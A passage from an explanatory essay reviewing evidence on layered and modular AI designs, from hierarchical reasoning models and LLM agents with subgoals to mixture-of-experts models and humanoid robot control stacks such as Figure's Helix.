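HRM is only a partial test of the layered proposal. Its planner passes down a changing state instead of an explicit subgoal. The two modules also learn together from the final answer, so neither was ever a finished narrow system.

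HRM's best-known result came from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same change to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7, both far larger. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on variations of only 1,000 examples, while the language models solved none.

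Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent ways a module's activity varies:

*PR* = (*λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ)² / (*λ*₁² + … + *λ*ₙ²)

Each *λ* (lambda) is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal directions give a ratio of 4, and the ratio falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate. Before training, the planner's and worker's ratios were both close to 41. After training on Sudoku, the planner's was about 90 and the worker's about 30. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is only correlational, so the resemblance to the cortex could be real but contribute nothing to the score.

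Wang and colleagues compare HRM with a transformer, the standard network design behind large language models, and report that HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1. But they credit that gain to the hierarchy and the adaptive number of rounds together, so other researchers had to test the two separately.

### Where the score came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the most detailed ablations. HRM scored 32% on 100 puzzles that are not available online, compared with about 41% on the public puzzles. This drop was at the high end of normal variation, but ARC Prize would have expected a much larger one if HRM had been overfitted to the public set. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

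ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two performed equally well with a single round. HRM did better with more rounds, but it also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

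The outer loop mattered much more. A second round added 13 points to the score, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. The loop helped most during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one to answer scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports in *Less is More* that repeated refinement raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed hierarchy raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%.

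Another ablation tested how much HRM's score depends on transfer from other tasks. HRM normally trains on 960 tasks, including the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles but not the answers to their test grids. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, the score fell from 41% to 31%, so training on the evaluation puzzles alone produced about three-quarters of the original score. Even the remaining 31% may include some transfer between those 400 puzzles. A different system that trains on each puzzle separately scores 21%, and ARC Prize guesses that HRM would score about the same under that restriction.

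It is fair to learn from a puzzle's worked examples, since people also study them before they answer. But a person can do this with a puzzle they have never seen before. HRM attaches an identifier to every puzzle and learns what each identifier means during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not included in that training. If the dinner robot worked this way, it would need a new identifier for the pressure cooker and another training session before it could use the cooker.

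### Taking out the slow module

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the planner. The original model has four network layers in each of its two modules, so they gave the worker all eight to keep the size the same. Without the planner, the model performed as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), where one network with only two network layers does both jobs. TRM keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without mentioning the brain. One holds the current answer, and the other holds the reasoning used to improve it. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On the hard Sudoku puzzles, a 5-million-parameter version reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with HRM's 55%. Giving the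 two jobs to separate networks doubled the number of parameters and lowered accuracy to 82.4%. Nachum and colleagues found the opposite for the ant, so whether separate networks help seems to depend on the task.

However, TRM still needed its two states. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them into one, accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles fell to 71.9%. This drop was the best remaining evidence for something like a slow layer and a fast one.

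Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, explain the drop as a failure to generalise. In their own runs, a network with a single state solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but at most 57.4% of new ones. They fixed this by letting each number in the state change at its own speed:

new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × latest output

If *a* is 1, each output completely replaces the one before, but if *a* is 1/49, the slowest speed used, an output from 30 steps ago still has 54% of its original weight. The network's answer comes only from the slower half of the numbers. Small random changes to the speeds during training stop the network from relying on exact timing.

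With the same data, parameters and computation, this model beat TRM by 3.8 points on the hard Sudoku puzzles and by 8.4 points on a collection of other pencil puzzles, and it matched TRM on mazes. Glass and colleagues think the slow part works by making it harder for the network to memorise answers. If they are right, a difference in speed is useful even without a separate planner or any planning.

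Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, reached a similar conclusion with a transformer that runs its network layers in a loop. With computation held equal, a looped transformer scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best transformer without a loop scored 23.75% and had eight times as many parameters. Two further changes, to the network's internal functions and its training, produced their final model. They also ran HRM and TRM themselves, so the scores differ from the published ones:

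| Model | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Slow planner and fast worker | 34.4% | 5.4% | 63.9% |
| TRM | One network, two states | 40.0% | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | One looped transformer | 53.8% | 16.0% | 77.6% |

These scores count only one answer per puzzle, which is stricter than the usual two attempts. The model that Glass and colleagues published in November 2026 reaches about 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and a little over 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so small networks of this kind have not advanced much on these benchmarks in a year, while large language models have. In December 2026, the leading language models scored between 70% and 81% in the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games that HRM was not built to play. HRM's lead over the language models of early 2025 is not evidence of how it compares with today's.

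### Failures on puzzles with one empty cell

HRM's failures on easy puzzles cast further doubt on its planning. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM Sudoku grids with only one row or one cell left to fill. Although it could solve puzzles that defeat most people, it sometimes got a grid with a single empty cell completely wrong. At other times it found the answer in the first rounds and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time.

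The cause was probably the training data, which contained only extremely hard puzzles. HRM therefore had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When Ren and Liu added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the empty cells filled in, the failures on simple grids disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

They also followed individual puzzles from round to round. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as it would if HRM were refining a plan. But on a single hard puzzle, the error usually stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero, or never drops. Ren and Liu compare this to guessing, because the network settles on a plausible-looking state and may get stuck there if it is wrong. Giving it more varied guesses, along with the easier training puzzles, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

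Even within Sudoku, HRM had learned a narrower skill than a human solver has. A person who can solve the hardest Sudokus can also fill in the last cell of an easy one, because both tasks use the same rules.

### How long a subgoal should last

HRM's planner never states a subgoal, so a fairer test might give it one. Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, added a signal that tells the worker which direction to move its state in, and varied how many steps each signal lasted. The measure was the model's loss, a number that falls as its predictions improve:

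| Steps each subgoal lasted | Loss |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 | 1.674 |
| 2 | 1.638 |
| 3 | 1.544 |

A subgoal that changed at every step was worse than none. Keeping each subgoal for three steps worked best, and the loss stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 for anything from three to eight steps. This makes sense for the dinner robot too. It could still make dinner from a slightly outdated menu, but a top layer that changed the menu every minute would be worse than no top layer.

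The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When Chadha repeated the three-step version five times, the average loss was 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so its advantage over the version without subgoals was only about one standard deviation. At least one of the five runs did worse than that version. The versions used equal computation, but Chadha measured the loss on training data, which is a poor guide to how many new puzzles the model would solve.

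### Planning and acting in language-model agents

The best recent evidence for layers comes from language-model agents in text-based tasks. The most common test is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. A typical task is to find a cup, clean it and put it in a cabinet.

*CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) divides the work between a planner and an actor, both running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The planner chooses a subgoal, such as "examine the mailbox". The actor carries it out in up to 35 steps and can hand control back early if the subgoal turns out to be impossible. After each attempt, the system updates a written record of where things are and what it has learned, which the planner reads before choosing the next subgoal.

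CoEx completed 93.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, while ReAct, a flat agent that reasons and acts one step at a time, completed 61.9%. CoEx finished five of 20 text adventure games, and ReAct finished two. But WALL-E, which also plans single actions, completed 95% of the ALFWorld tasks after learning rules from earlier attempts. The written record may therefore have helped CoEx at least as much as the separate planner did.

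Kim and Hwang's ablation does not separate the two, because it compares CoEx with another system, HiAgent, instead of removing CoEx's planner. In HiAgent, one agent handles both subgoals and actions, but its memory also differs from CoEx's. CoEx solved 73.3% of a set of planning problems and HiAgent solved 66.7%. If the set had 30 problems, which would fit these percentages, the difference was two problems.

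The amount of computation may not have been equal either. The actor used about 70% of CoEx's computation, and planning and record-keeping used the rest. If the actor used as much as a flat agent would, the whole system would use about 43% more than the flat agent. Kim and Hwang report these shares but not whether ReAct would improve if it were given as much computation as CoEx.

Two studies from 2026 trained their agents by trial and error, which allows a closer comparison. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a single language model write three things at every turn: whether to keep or replace the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. The training method scores each subgoal by the combined result of all the actions taken under it, and each action by how well it served the subgoal. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared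 with 90.8% for the best earlier method, which was flat.

Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that HiPER often changed its mind. By the end of training, it was replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn on more than half of all turns. Their method, STAC, adds a small penalty for replacing a subgoal after one turn and another for keeping one for eight turns or more. They compared four training methods on two small language models. GRPO and GiGPO are flat. The figures are average success rates on ALFWorld over three runs:

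| Method | Type | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Flat | 37.5% | 7.8% |
| GiGPO | Flat | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| HiPER | Layered | 83.3% | 28.6% |
| STAC | Layered, with steadier subgoals | 91.4% | 52.1% |

With STAC, the Qwen3 agent kept each subgoal for about four turns on average. STAC scored 8.1 points higher than HiPER there, but with only three runs, the plausible range for that advantage runs from almost zero to 16 points. The methods ranked in the same order for Qwen3 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where STAC reached 69.3% and the flat methods reached at most 51.3%.

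The gap between the flat and layered methods on Qwen3 is too large to dismiss, but lasting subgoals can't explain all of it. HiPER beat GiGPO by 24 points on ALFWorld even though many of its subgoals lasted only one turn. Writing down an intention before acting may help by itself, and so may the way HiPER assigns credit. Hamidi and colleagues gave every method 150 training updates of 128 simulated episodes each, but they didn't match the amount of text or the total computation. The layered agents write extra text at every turn and train a second network to estimate how well things are going, which GRPO and GiGPO do without. A stricter ablation would give a flat agent the same second network and let it write just as much before each action.

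HiPER and STAC also differ from the proposed stack in using the same language model to choose the subgoals and carry them out. That model had learned about cups, cabinets and shopping from a huge body of text before this training began. The layers helped a broad model organise its work, so their success is not evidence that a narrow planner and a narrow worker would do as well.

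## Experiments on combining specialised parts

A direct test of the layered proposal would join specialised parts and then give the whole system a task that no part had practised. Researchers usually create such tasks from new combinations of familiar elements, and the ability to handle these is called compositional generalisation. For example, a learner might train on red squares and blue circles and then be tested on a red circle.

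That example is hard because red always came with square and blue with circle in training, so the learner could take the word "red" to refer to the shape. Adding a red triangle and a blue triangle would remove the ambiguity. A learner that used them to separate colour from shape could name the red circle at once.

Learning the parts of a task separately could greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. A robot with 20 kitchen actions and 30 foods faces 600 pairs, but if it can learn the actions and foods separately, that number falls to 50.

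### How much data modules could save

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) build this saving into a theory of how much training data a network needs. Without modules, the amount grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the input can vary. Suppose a task has six inputs and a learner must see ten values of each. A network without modules has a million combinations to cover, while six modules that each receive one input have only ten values apiece. Boopathy and colleagues show that the amount of data a modular network needs need not grow with the number of inputs.

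The proof assumes that the task breaks down into parts, that each module receives only a few inputs, and that the answer is the sum of the modules' outputs. The modules must also match the parts of the task, and ordinary training often fails to produce this match. On a task built from sine waves, a plain network needed less data than a modular one that started from random settings. The modular network did best only after Boopathy and colleagues added a procedure for choosing which aspects of the input each module receives. Even then, the amount of data it needed grew with the size of the task, contrary to the theory.

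Modules that do match the task can help a network go well beyond its training. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests this with functions such as *e* to the power −(*x*₁² + *x*₂²), a bell-shaped hill. In the modular network, one block received only *x*₁ and another only *x*₂. Each block learned to square its input, and the network gave good answers far outside the range of its training examples, where fully connected networks did worse. But the experimenters had chosen wiring that suited the function.

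### Twenty thousand networks and a perfect router

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much depends on matching modules to tasks. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a label that says which rule to apply. One rule might be to double the first number and add the second, and another to subtract three times the second from the first. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had exactly one module for each. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks of four designs:

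| Design | What decides which module to use |
|---|---|
| Single network | Nothing, because it has no modules |
| Modular | The modules' own confidence, based on the numbers and the label |
| Modular, label only | A learned router that receives only the label |
| Perfectly specialised | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised networks won most of the comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn which module should handle each rule beat single networks only narrowly, and single networks were sometimes better when there were few rules. Routing by the label alone improved the results, but they were still worse than those of the perfectly specialised networks.

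The usual fault was collapse, in which some modules do almost nothing while others cover several rules. One of the measures that Mittal and colleagues used is

*C* = 1 − *R* × *p*

where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the work done by the least-used one. With four modules sharing the work equally, *p* is 0.25 and *C* is 0. If the least-used module does only 5% of the work, *C* rises to 0.8. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have been most useful.

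This result gives the layered proposal some support. Engineers who build each specialist separately and decide when to use it can avoid collapse, because they do the router's job themselves. They can't do that for an appliance they did not foresee, such as the pressure cooker, so the routing problem remains in those cases. The experiment also provides little evidence about new skills, because its tests outside the training range used more widely spread numbers or longer sequences, but no new rules.

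### When modules recombine

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, asked what training would let a modular learner handle combinations it had never seen. They built a "teacher" network with a set of hidden modules. For each task, the teacher mixed a few modules into a small network and used it to produce examples. A "student" with modules of its own saw the examples but not the recipe. Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly can recover the teacher's modules (or an equivalent set) under three conditions:

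- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect the modules, so that no group of them appears only apart from the rest.
- The student is not much larger than the teacher. Otherwise it can give every training task a module of its own and never discover what the tasks share.

The number of combinations the student must see then grows only in proportion to the number of modules. That is far smaller than the total number of combinations, since there are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16.

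In experiments with limited data, modular students did well on new combinations, while two kinds of non-modular learner did badly. The modular students also did better in two simple grid worlds. In one, they had to predict the value of each move for an agent that preferred some object colours to others. In the other, they had to predict the right moves for goals that combined a maze, a target object, an action and a quarter of the map. But when Schug and colleagues left one of the teacher's modules out of training, the modular students did worse than the non-modular learners.

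The most important result for the layered stack came from training tasks that each used only one module. The students had trained on every module but combined them poorly, because the training never showed how the modules fit together. The red square and blue circle example has the same defect, and a stack of separately trained narrow systems has a similar one. The students had to infer everything from examples, but engineers can get round the problem by fixing a common format in advance, such as having the middle layer always name a tool and an object.

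Even the successful students did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had, so a robot that had practised three-step recipes might struggle with a five-step one. The amount of data they needed also seemed to grow quickly as the teacher gained modules.

### Plain networks can recombine skills too

Two years later, some of the same researchers found that built-in modules were not necessary. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain networks on similar tasks, built from up to three of 16 modules, each at one of six strengths. Combinations of three modules alone allow more than 120,000 tasks. As the researchers increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, performance on unseen tasks became nearly perfect. They measured it with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always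 guessing the average. The score was between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on how they described the task to the network, and 0.97 when they gave examples instead.

Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation for why larger networks did not generalise worse, despite having more room to memorise. Memorising every combination takes a network that grows exponentially with the number of modules in a task. They prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the total number of modules. Training seems to favour this simpler solution, although they could not prove that training always finds it.

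The successful networks also represented the parts of a task separately. A simple program could identify which modules the current task used from a network's activity, and the more accurately it did so, the better the network handled new combinations. The researchers found the same relationship in image generators asked to draw familiar things in new combinations.

Plain networks still did worse if a module was missing or rare in the training data, or if groups of modules never appeared together. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for images. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to fix this. Increasing the variety of concepts helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

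Modules therefore seem to save data, but they don't seem necessary for combining skills. Redhardt and colleagues agree that architecture affects efficiency, and in their experiments transformers needed fewer training tasks than simpler networks. Needing less training may matter a great deal for a robot that can practise only a limited amount. But with or without modules, these learners could only recombine what their training had covered.

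### Specialists inside a single network

Other researchers have taken the opposite approach, training one network on many tasks and then looking for specialised parts. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a small network on 20 simple tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. Groups of units formed that were active mainly in particular tasks, although nobody had divided the network into modules. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed largely separate parts for the two tasks. Disabling the units most important for one task did much less harm to the other.

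A specialised part can also handle less than a whole task. In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo described patterns of activity that networks like Yang's used in several tasks, for example to hold a direction in memory. A network that had learned some tasks could learn a related one quickly by reusing these patterns, much as the monkeys in an earlier section reused their representation of colour.

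Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, extended the search to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron they calculated

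contribution = (activity on one version − activity on the other) × effect of that activity on the answer

They then compared the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same area and 3.0% between tasks in different areas. To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers gave them the activity that belonged to the other version of the problem and measured the loss of accuracy:

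| Area the altered neurons served | Loss on other tasks in that area | Loss in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Some of the overlap within areas is to be expected, because the tasks included the same kinds of sum written in digits and in words. But arithmetic also shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning, as it does in the brain. GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the division appears with the ability to reason and does not simply reflect different vocabulary.

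In these language models, a single training process, predicting the next word across a vast range of text, produced a broad ability and the specialised parts together. The same could be true of people, as Cannell argued when he described the adult brain's specialists as the products of a universal learner. The brain's specialised regions therefore don't establish that specialised parts produced its general intelligence, which is what supporters of the stack infer from them.

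Han and colleagues are more favourable to modules. They think specialisation prevents interference, since a change that improves arithmetic is less likely to damage social reasoning if the two use different neurons. If so, any capable system may tend to develop specialised parts, and designers may do well to encourage them. This is a good reason to expect an AGI to contain modules, but it isn't a reason to think that joining separately trained modules would produce one. The specialised groups of neurons also aren't layers in the proposal's sense, because no group sets goals for another, although language neurons appear earlier in the network than the others.

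### The experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain parts called experts, a name that suggests the specialists in the proposal. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, instead of one large one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

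Cohere's Command A+, released in 2026, has 128 experts. It selects eight of them for each token and also uses one that is always active. There are about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Only 25 billion of the model's 218 billion parameters are active at a time, and developers use this design mainly because it saves computation.

These experts are not narrow AIs. Unlike a chess program, an expert taken out of a language model can't do any task by itself, because it only turns one list of numbers into another for the rest of the network to use. All the experts train together on the same objective, and they share the parts of the model that relate words to one another. The router also chooses experts for each token rather than for each task, so the text of a single recipe may pass through most of them.

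The experts could still have specialised in subjects during training. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested this in Command A+ by disabling experts, with the groupings fixed before the test. According to its subtitle, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". An expert that is often active for a subject may not be necessary for it. This is compatible with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found, because those were in different models and did not have to follow boundaries an engineer had drawn.

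### A planner with parts named after the brain

Some designers do give the parts of a language-model system separate jobs, and take the jobs from neuroscience. Taylor Webb and colleagues built a planner of this kind in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), which they published in final form in 2025. It has six modules, several of which they compare to regions of the prefrontal cortex:

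| Module | Job | Region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Breaks the goal into subgoals | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the result of a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Judges how promising that result is | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides when a subgoal is complete | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

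One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the planner solved roughly three-quarters of the problems, whereas GPT-4 alone solved about a tenth. The planner also did better than GPT-4 alone at finding routes through networks of rooms and on other planning problems. Removing the monitor lowered the Tower of Hanoi score the most, mainly because the system then proposed many illegal moves. Removing the task decomposer or the search through possible moves also lowered the score.

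Every module was GPT-4 with different instructions, so, as with HiPER and STAC, the ablations show only that dividing the work helped a broad model. The researchers also had to write some of those instructions for each kind of task. They suggest training smaller models as modules that work across many tasks, which would remove the need for task-specific instructions and be closer to the layered proposal.

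Newer models no longer need such help with puzzles of this size. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave the Tower of Hanoi to models that had learned to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, usually solved it with five disks but failed with ten disks. The five-disk puzzle takes 31 moves, while no three-disk problem needs more than seven. The comparison is inexact because Apple's puzzles always began with all the disks on one peg, and the solution to that version is widely known. Software around a model can still help, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, but there it preserved the model's own reasoning rather than dividing the work among modules.

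### Four brain networks in one language model

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built the specialised parts into a single language model. They started with a small model of about a billion parameters and made four copies of each layer. The copies became experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each named after a network in the human brain. A router sends every token to one expert in each layer.

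In the first of three training stages, the experts learned from 3,055 worked examples, in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it. The router then learned to choose among the experts. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 general examples. The experts kept their separate roles through this last stage, even though nothing enforced them any longer.

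The specialisation was real. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores in mathematics, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Without the language expert, the model usually did no better than chance on anything. The benefit to overall performance was much smaller. The researchers compared the model with an ordinary one and with one whose experts had received sentences at random in the first stage:

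| Starting model | No experts | Random experts | Brain-labelled experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7% | 37.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8% | 33.6% | 36.3% |

These are averages over several reasoning benchmarks. The random experts are the most useful comparison because they separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having four experts. Meaningful labels were better than random ones, especially for Llama, but brain-labelled experts beat no experts by only 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points. The model with experts also stored about four times as many copies of each network layer, although it used only one copy per token. In a later version that included 3-billion-parameter models, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) claim more modestly that the design "outperforms or matches" comparable models. They put more weight on people being able to see which expert is active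 and steer the model by switching experts off.

Ordinary models of similar size have done far better without brain-labelled parts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the versions with experts scored 45.5% and 34.7%, while Alibaba reported above 70% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary 2024 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The difference probably comes from training data, so it doesn't show that the experts did harm, but it does show that they contributed little by comparison.

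AlKhamissi and colleagues mention physical reasoning as a possible fifth expert, since people seem to have a separate brain network for it. They do not know whether they could add another expert without retraining the whole model.

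## Layered control in working robots and cars

Several companies now build humanoid robots that run on stacked layers of control. These robots resemble the three-layer robots of the 1990s, but trained networks have replaced most of the hand-written rules. Their designs show which layers engineers keep narrow, which they make general, and whether they train the layers together.

### Three networks in one humanoid

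Helix, a control system from the robot maker Figure, is one of the closest matches to the proposed stack. The first version, described in Figure's *Helix*, appeared in February 2025 and controlled only a robot's upper body. System 2 was a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, trained on internet data before Figure connected it to a robot. System 1 was a much smaller network that turned System 2's output into movements. When someone asked for "the desert item", System 2 linked the phrase to a toy cactus and System 1 picked the cactus up.

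In January 2026 Helix 02 extended control to the whole body and added a third network, System 0, underneath the other two. In the table, the sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and the speed of System 2 are those of the original Helix, and the other details come from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Network | Job | Parameters | Updates per second | What it sends down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and orders the actions | 7 billion | 7–9 | A list of numbers that encodes the current goal |
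| System 1 | Combines that goal with readings from cameras, fingertips and joints | 80 million | 200 | A target for every joint |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced as it follows the targets | 10 million | 1,000 | Motor commands |

The layers need different speeds because the robot keeps moving between updates. Figure's current robot has a top walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). At that speed it travels about 15 cm between two updates of System 2, but only about 1 mm between two updates of System 0. System 2 updates eight times a second, which is too slow to catch a stumble. System 0 can't replace it, because a network with 10 million parameters is far too small to identify which objects belong in a desert. The mountain-biking experiment illustrated the same advantage of combining fast and slow loops.

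Only System 0 is clearly narrow, because all it can do is follow joint targets and stay upright. System 1 handles a wide range of movements, but it depends on System 2 for its goals. System 2 is a general model that Figure adapted to robots.

Figure trained Systems 1 and 2 of the original Helix together. The training signal passed back through System 1 into System 2 and adjusted both, and no engineer decided what the numbers passing between them should mean. Figure also delayed System 2's signals during training to match their lag in use, so System 1 learned to work with slightly outdated goals. System 0, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, learned separately by imitating over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments running at once.

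Helix 02 also removed the hand-designed division between walking and handling objects. Many earlier humanoids had a separate controller for each, so they had to walk, stop, steady themselves and then reach. Figure explains that the two jobs are hard to separate because lifting something shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. System 1 now directs the arms and legs together. In one demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order, and closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The company filmed this itself, and one successful run does not show how often the robot fails.

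System 2, the top layer of Helix 02, plans less far ahead than the dinner robot's top layer. It can take an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and sequence actions over several minutes, but nothing in Helix 02 schedules groceries for Thursday. That would take another layer above System 2, or a memory that lasts for days.

### How Google, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence divide the work

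Version 1.5 of Google DeepMind's robot control system, from September 2025, used two models. The planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, divided a job into steps and sent each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turned images and instructions into movements. Both were versions of the general model Gemini, so neither was a narrow AI before Google joined them.

Google has since updated both parts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that is better at understanding video, using software tools and coordinating several robots. The matching VLA controls a humanoid's whole body, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), but *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its dexterity still lagged. Google released another VLA in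 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists dexterity, reliability and safety among the improvements.

Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has nearly the same layout as the first Helix. A vision-language model runs about 10 times a second and guides an action network that runs 120 times a second. Nvidia trained the two together, but in the next version, N1.5, it froze the vision-language model so that robot training could not change it. In Nvidia's tests on a humanoid, the robot followed its instructions 93.3% of the time, up from 46.6%. Nvidia had improved other parts too, so the freeze may account for only some of the gain. In N1.6, it unfroze the top four layers of the vision-language model. In March 2026 it previewed GR00T N2, which instead learns to predict both how a scene will change and the robot's actions.

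The start-up Physical Intelligence had a similar problem with joint training. In 2025 it found that training signals from a newly added action network could damage the knowledge already in its vision-language model. It blocked those signals and used a different one to train the model on movement. Training everything together is therefore not always best when an untrained part is added to one that already has valuable general knowledge.

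Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a robot-control model for cleaning homes that were not in its training data. When told to clean a kitchen, the model first writes a short subgoal, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. Because one model does both, the two levels of control share most of what it has learned. In the company's own ablation, this version performed best, followed by one that was trained to write subgoals but did not write them when controlling the robot. Much of the benefit of subgoals therefore seems to have come from training the model to write them.

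A later model, π0.7, can also work from pictures of intermediate results, which another model generates. In Meta's tests of V-JEPA 2, people had to supply such pictures for the longer tasks. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can follow instructions in unfamiliar rooms for jobs that involve several steps and various kitchen appliances. It also reports that the model enabled one type of robot to fold laundry without any examples of that robot doing so. This is transfer between robot bodies, although the company ran the tests itself.

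### Chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure claimed that the first Helix could pick up thousands of new objects, but gave no success rate. It published much better evidence in September 2026 with the model's successor, Helix 2.5. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent robots in to do three chores, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video. Figure collected no training data in those homes and kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of the training data for the chores.

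Some of the robots ran a version of Helix 2.5 that had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human activity. Others ran a version that had the same architecture and the same training for each chore, but no earlier training on Index. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists the results:

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
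|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
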